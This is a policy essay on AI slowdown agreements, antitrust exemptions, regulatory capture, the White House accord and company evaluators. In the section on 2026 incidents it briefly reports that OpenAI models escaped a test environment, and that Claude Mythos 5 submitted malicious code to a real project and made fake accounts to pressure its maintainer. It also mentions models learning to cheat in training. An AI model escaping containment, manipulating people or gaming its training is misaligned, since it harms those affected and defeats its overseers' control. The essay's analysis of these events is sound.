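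Agreements to slow down need closer supervision than the bill provides. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not have to wait for its approval, and the department would need to go to court to stop them. The notice would be secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn that an agreement existed. The clause that bars companies from using the bill to fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts refers only to the part about sharing information. A slowdown agreement that openly fixed prices would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but one that merely kept prices up because nobody released a better model would be harder to judge.

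The same test might also disappoint the companies by leaving their lawyers almost as worried as before. In the earlier example, each company gained $3 billion by skipping a model. A plaintiff would certainly argue that this gain was part of the purpose, and the companies would have to prove otherwise.

A few changes would make the bill safer for the public and more useful to an honest company. Congress could require an independent evaluator to confirm the risk, require that the notice be published with any dangerous details removed, and make each agreement expire after a few months unless the Justice Department renewed it.

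Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Amodei's essay gave that effort new significance.

### "Moat-digging"

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from its competitors.

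A joint slowdown would do little by itself to protect the four leading companies from competition, because if they stopped for six months, everyone else would have six months to catch up. The more natural accusation is that the companies would form a cartel, a group of competitors that agree not to compete. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they proposed a structure for safety talks among the companies.

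The accusation that AI companies want regulation to shut out competitors is stronger if they get an antitrust exemption along with new regulations. The leading companies could then agree to slow down while the law prevented smaller ones from overtaking them. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both.

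A sincere company could want both binding rules and an exemption that lets companies make their own agreement, because Congress is slow and an agreement might reduce the danger in the meantime. But this combination, which Ferguson had identified, deserves the most suspicion. A legislator could address this by ending any exemption as soon as binding rules took effect, since the companies would then no longer need their own agreement.

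### Letting the government set the pace

Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, though the least likely to come soon. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a defined danger threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, so nobody could accuse it of conspiring with its competitors. A law would also bind companies that had refused to join an agreement, and Congress would have to debate its terms in public. The principles Amodei published in November include a government power of this kind.

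In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 55 percent of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73 percent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

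The White House showed no interest in a slowdown. On 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Companies that wanted a slowdown could therefore accurately say that they could not count on the government to order one.

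A government that wanted to set the pace of AI development would need testers it could trust. The Commerce Department's testing centre is supposed to be independent, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If that office wants American AI to advance as fast as possible, the testers may feel pressure to find that models are safe. Under a different president, they might feel pressure to find them unsafe.

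### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators were the only part of Amodei's plan that Anthropic could begin without anyone's permission. They could learn things that an outside tester who sees only the finished model might miss, such as that the model learned to cheat during training, or that a manager ignored a problem an engineer had reported. Mattel made a similar argument for laboratories beside its production lines.

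Karpf agreed with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race, but asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. This is a serious objection to voluntary evaluation, because the company chooses and pays the evaluators, can end the arrangement and has no legal duty to act on their findings.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and approved accounts that hid the debts behind Enron's bankruptcy in 2001. Andersen's staff worked inside Enron's offices, so a lack of access does not explain the failure.

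Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers, and METR has no such powers.

Anthropic replies that it also wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. This would partly meet the objection, because a company could no longer send its evaluators away and its competitors would have to admit them too. But the evaluators would not be independent unless the law also decided who chose and paid them. Anthropic's June framework suggested paying evaluators from a common fund, while its October draft bill let the developer pay.

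### The White House accord

Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, using the president's preferred name for AI. Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed it, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that it asks each company to establish:

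1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any risk that it could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

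This structure is sensible, and large companies already use a similar one for their finances. An outside auditor can find what an internal team has missed or chosen not to mention. But the accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Amodei got a weaker version of his first step and none of his second.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, and no one can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves. He suggested that a board of about ten people might oversee it. Rugaber and colleagues found that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told them that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would protect the public.

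The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. Antitrust law is most tolerant of this kind of cooperation, as long as the companies discuss how to test a model and not when to release it. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later. If Congress does so, six large companies may already have written the standards that every newcomer has to meet. Smaller developers and independent scientists should therefore take part in the meetings, or at least be able to read and criticise the drafts.

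On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have until January to set standards for their controls and arrange board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have decided what the audits should check.

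## Does "better us than someone else" hold up?

An AI company that wants to keep building while the law restrains others has to show that AI is dangerous, that someone will build it regardless, that the company can build it more safely than others, and that restricting those others would help. By late 2026 there was evidence on all four claims, but the evidence that AI is dangerous was much better than the evidence that restricting others would help.

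### Warnings from people with something to sell

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. There is some truth to this, since a warning that a product could help someone attack a bank also shows customers how capable it is. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates in general as the Baptists in Yandle's theory, who give moral support to rules that others profit from.

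A company's interest makes its warning weaker evidence, but seldom worthless. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. If the company would warn you about 90 percent of dangerous models and 60 percent of safe ones, its warning should raise your estimate to 27 percent. If a scientist with nothing to sell would warn you about 70 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, the scientist's warning should raise your estimate from 20 percent to 64 percent. A company's warning should lower your estimate only if the company is more likely to warn about a safe model than a dangerous one.

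Several people who have warned about AI had little to gain. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely. According to Trent, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 and said that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years.

Coxon's resignation is good evidence that the fear inside Anthropic is sincere, but weaker evidence that it is justified. People who work together on a danger can talk one another into exaggerating it, and Hubinger's figure is a judgement that nobody can test.

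Legislators don't have to determine how likely extinction is, though, because the danger of cyberattacks would justify some regulation even if the worst predictions turned out to be wrong. After the software flaws that Anthropic's model found and the break-in at Hugging Face, the evidence for that danger no longer depends on a seller's word.

### How each new company adds to the race

Some of DeepMind's founders were worried about dangerous AI when they started the company in 2010. OpenAI's founders set up a rival in 2015, partly because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control the technology alone. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more caution founded Anthropic in 2021. Each group could cite the companies already in the race as a reason to join, and by joining gave the next group another reason.

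Amodei replies that a careful company can improve the others' conduct through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would show that a safety practice is affordable, and competition for staff and customers would then push other companies to adopt it. He asks recruits who accept a job because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it.

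Amodei gave earlier examples at the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic published its method of training a model to follow a set of written principles so that others could use it, and held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, which promise stronger precautions as models become more dangerous. But Yew and Judge (2025), who describe these frameworks in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, see them partly as a way to avoid binding rules, and a company might copy a competitor's framework for the same reason.

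Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade, because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

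The disagreement is over the size of two opposing effects. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10 percent without Anthropic. Its example makes other companies more careful, which cuts the chance to 8 percent. But its competition also brings dangerous models a year sooner, and losing that year of safety research adds 3 percentage points. The chance is then 11 percent, so the world is worse off with Anthropic. If the lost year adds only 1 point, the chance is 9 percent and the world is better off. Nobody has measured either effect, and Anthropic's founders, staff and shareholders all have reasons to estimate them in its favor.

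Some safety advocates think that outsiders should treat AI companies as ordinary profit-seekers, whatever their founders believe. A frontier company needs enormous sums from investors and suppliers of computing power, who expect a return and would take their money to a competitor if the company held back its best models for long. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit, but it still has to pay for its next model. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, and observed that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Before selling its shares to the public, Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

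The two views of Anthropic usually predict the same behaviour, because safety work also attracts staff and customers. Their predictions differ when a precaution is expensive and nobody outside the company would notice its absence, which is also when outsiders have the least evidence.

People can also keep believing that someone else will build a technology after the reasons for believing it are gone. In an essay on principles for the race to build AI, Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, uses the Manhattan Project as a warning about accepting a lesser horror to prevent a greater one. Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project went on, and the United States used the bomb against Japan that August. A company that justifies its work by saying that AI is inevitable should therefore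 say what evidence would change its position, and check regularly for that evidence.

Competition with China is the hardest part of the argument to dismiss. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and no American law can make Chinese developers stop. But he also supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, and argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. To the extent that those controls work, an American company has less basis for claiming that it must hurry.

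### Skill, money and the incidents of 2026

The leading companies can afford safety teams, secure computers and months of testing, but these resources do not guarantee safety. Boar's Head could afford to keep its factory clean and did not. Three incidents in 2026 involved AI companies with as much money and expertise as any in the industry.

The first came in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment. The same month, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. In October, eSecurity Planet reported that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers'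 details, but said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and had not reached its models.

These incidents are little guide to how a smaller company would have performed. A start-up with poor monitoring might never learn that its model had broken into anything, so its record would look cleaner. Judging the argument requires comparing companies, for example by the number of serious incidents per thousand hours of testing, but they do not report incidents consistently enough for that. More than one developer also presents itself as more careful than the rest, so at least one of them must be wrong.

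The Mythos 5 test also gives reason to doubt that government inspectors will solve the problem. The institute, a government body, ran the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Rules about containing a dangerous model should therefore apply to its testers as well as to the company that built it.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that past competence is not enough. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Looking for weaknesses before starting counts in Anthropic's favour, but the delay also means that one of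 the richest developers did not think its precautions were good enough for its next model. A licence based on how it handled the last one would therefore soon be out of date.

### What exclusion can do when anyone can download a model

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3. In blind tests of front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that users see), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. It was also cheaper, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights on 27 July. The American government had made Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models about five weeks before Kimi K3 was released.

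David Sacks took this as proof that the United States was "tying itself in knots" while the rest of the world ignored its rules. He had a point about their reach, since American regulators cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. But a model can match frontier models at building attractive web pages, a narrow skill, and still be much worse at finding software flaws or giving advice on biological weapons, the abilities the rules address.

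Keeping a dangerous ability out of general use for a few months can still be worthwhile. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and the companies responsible can repair 150 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after six months, 100 of those flaws will still be open, compared with 700 if they get one after two months. The delay only helps if somebody uses it to make repairs, so a company that asks for restricted access should be able to show how many repairs the restriction has led to.

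The head start also gets shorter as computing gets cheaper. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expected the cost of obtaining an expensive ability to fall to about a tenth within a year. Once anyone can download a model with that ability, stopping Anthropic from selling one protects almost nobody, and it may push customers towards a model with no safeguards. An exclusion therefore needs an end date, or at least a regular check on what others have published.

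Open-weight models make misuse harder to prevent, partly because, as Ball notes, their developers often cannot monitor how people use them. In 2025 he still thought the benefits of frontier open-weight models for competition, science and the spread of the technology probably outweighed the additional risk, but he warned that this could change.

It is also dangerous for only three or four companies to have the most capable AI, because their executives, or a government that controls them, can then decide who may use it and for what. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open model can keep working if an American company changes its terms or the Commerce Department issues another order like the one in June.

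Both dangers matter. Someone who uses a model to make a biological weapon could kill thousands of people in a week, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. Concentrated power usually grows more slowly, so competition law, courts and elections have some chance of restraining it. This difference is a reason to withhold the weights of a model that gives real help with mass killing. The case for restricting a model that mostly writes code and answers letters is weak, because the public would gain little safety and lose the protection that open models offer against concentrated power.

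### "If it is so dangerous, why build it?"

People who ask this question are accusing AI companies of inconsistency, and they usually mean to suggest that the companies don't believe their own warnings. The companies might not, but the warnings can still be true. Philip Morris was right that smoking was dangerous while it went on selling Marlboro. A company's hypocrisy is a reason to write the rule without its help, but the rule is unnecessary only if the warning is false.

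Amodei answers that AI's risk depends on how people build it and so isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. This position is at least consistent, because someone who expects a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if they stay out and a 9 percent chance if they join in can both fear AI and build it.

But everybody else bears the 9 percent risk too, and no company has asked them. Even the best surgeon needs the patient's consent. This objection applies even if the company is sincere and has estimated the risk correctly, so it seems more serious than the charge of hypocrisy. It also supports legislation, since an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how much risk the public should accept.

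A company would probably do most to make its warnings believable by accepting limits that somebody else can enforce. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 included penalties tied to global revenue and a government power to block its models. According to The Decoder, it also barred outside evaluators from having financial ties to the developer. The company's draft bill in October was weaker on both blocking and evaluators, so its record here is mixed. Supporting a principle is easy, so the better test will be what its lobbyists do when a strict bill is close to passing.

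Giving up revenue is harder to fake. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead. He called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up nearly half its lead. But the delay was not a pure sacrifice, because better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, and the company presented the delay as an example to others in the essay that announced it. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, finds that it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes does not.

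The company could also stop. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, but he names no test result or event that would convince it of this. DuPont made a similar pledge about CFCs, but refused to stop when senators first reminded it of the pledge. Anthropic could make its promise far more credible by publishing the findings that would make it stop and letting an outside body decide whether it had reached them.

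### "Regulatory capture" as a slogan

People who distrust a company that asks for rules should be equally wary of those who ask for none. In a statement about Kimi K3, Sacks warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Language like this makes a rule sound corrupt without identifying a flaw in it. Any business that would rather not comply can use such language, including the companies that the economists' theory of regulatory capture was meant to expose.

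Some evidence suggests that AI companies shift policy towards weak rules more often than towards strict ones. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were more worried about companies weakening rules than about companies tightening them. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* listed 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. This count shows that journalists reported a lot of lobbying, but not how often the lobbying changed a law, and articles about other events might have given a different picture.

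Asking critics which rule they would accept is one way to tell a serious complaint about regulatory capture from a slogan. The safety advocates who attacked Anthropic's draft bill could point to the FRONTIER Act, which would license evaluators. Sacks has conceded that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, so a legislator could fairly ask him to list them.

Some critics have a principled case for fewer rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that societies respond to a new technology with wonder, then fear, and then laws that protect established companies. Legislators cannot know how the technology will develop, large companies help write the rules, and agencies struggle to update them later. Dickinson would therefore rely mostly on general laws about fraud, negligence and contracts, which courts can adapt to new cases.

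The tobacco law supports part of this. Congress chose a date in 2007 with cigarettes in mind, but the date later made it harder to sell a less harmful product. Existing law can also do more than AI companies sometimes imply. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC and a critic of large technology companies, who thinks the agency could enforce current law against the AI industry much more aggressively.

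But courts mostly award compensation after the harm is done. If a company worth $100 million releases a model that causes $10 billion in damage, its victims can recover at most a cent on the dollar. The company also has too little reason to be careful, because it cannot lose more than it has. For harms of that size, the law needs to require tests or insurance beforehand, even at some risk of regulatory capture.

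### Safety tools that help companies avoid the law

Safety language can also help a company avoid existing laws. Yew and Judge take their approach from Tim Wu, a legal scholar who studied in 2003 how file-sharing programs were designed to avoid copyright law. They distinguish technology that helps a company avoid a current law from technology that helps it influence a future one.

Encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. When Meta encrypts messages end to end, only the people in the conversation can read them. This protects users and also spares Meta the expense of dealing with government demands for messages it can no longer read.

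Synthetic data, which a program generates, is another example. A company can argue that privacy law does not cover this data because it describes no real person, and that copyright does not cover it because no human made it. Adobe promoted its Firefly image generator as a tool that did not infringe copyright, but as much as 14 percent of Firefly's training data may have come from Midjourney, another image generator, which had learned from real pictures.

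Their best example of influence on future laws concerns safety tests. In 2024 Anthropic, commenting on California's SB 1047, called the early state of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had made a similar point to the American government in 2023. But the companies' voluntary frameworks depend on the same tests. It is hard to see why a law could not require a test that is reliable enough for a company to decide that a model is safe to release. If the tests are less reliable than that, the voluntary frameworks protect the public less than they appear to.

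The companies could reply that they can correct a mistaken policy in a week, while Congress may take years to correct a law. This is a good reason to let an agency update the tests, but a weaker reason to have no law. Anthropic proposed compulsory testing in June 2026, so by then it no longer treated the science as too young for that.

Yew and Judge do not claim that these tools fail to protect people, or that companies adopt them in bad faith. That makes their argument more careful, but it also means the label "anti-regulatory" could fit almost any effective privacy tool. A regulator assessing one should ask which legal duty the company avoids by using it, and whether the tool protects people as well as the duty did.

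A weak safety law can also reduce safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, used game theory to study a developer that builds a general model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. They found that badly designed minimum requirements can lead the developer to rely on the second company for safety. Suppose the developer spends $6 million on safety and the second company spends $2 million. A new law makes the second company spend $5 million. The developer then cuts its own spending to $1 million because it expects the second company to catch the faults, and the total falls from $8 million to $6 million.

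This is a real concern about OpenAI's argument in Brussels in 2022 that general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves. Laufer and colleagues also found that better-designed rules could improve safety and leave both companies better off, which supports giving duties to the developer as well as its customers.

### Remedies for capture

Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, treats capture as a problem for AI safety rules and reviews possible remedies, including safeguards like those Wei and colleagues recommend. Wei and colleagues want more in-house technical experts in government and civil society, funding for researchers from outside the industry, stricter rules on transparency and ethics, more access to policymaking for civil society, and procedural safeguards within government.

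These measures are slow and cost public money, but they work whether or not a company is sincere. If an agency employs people who can test a model themselves, it does not have to guess why Anthropic says the model is dangerous. Such people are hard to hire, however. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, far more than a government normally pays.

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) made another proposal, for global markets in which companies would buy oversight from private regulators that governments license. They argued that governments work too slowly and have too little money to keep up with AI. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, so this idea too came partly from inside the industry. Its main weakness, which critics also found in Anthropic's draft bill, is that the most lenient regulators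 may win the customers unless the government checks the results and is willing to take licences away.

Ball's version is voluntary. A developer could choose oversight by a government-authorised private body and in return be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. If certification costs $10 million a year, a company that expects to lose $50 million a year in such lawsuits will sign up, but one that expects to lose $5 million will not. The scheme therefore depends on courts being willing to hold developers responsible, and it could miss a careless company that does not expect anyone to sue.

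Ball's proposal would also leave some victims with nobody to sue except the criminal who misused the model, who may have no money or be impossible to find. By November 2026 Amodei opposed this kind of exchange, arguing that a company should remain liable for failing to take reasonable care even if it had obeyed every AI safety law. On that point he was asking for a stricter rule for his own company than Ball's proposal would impose.
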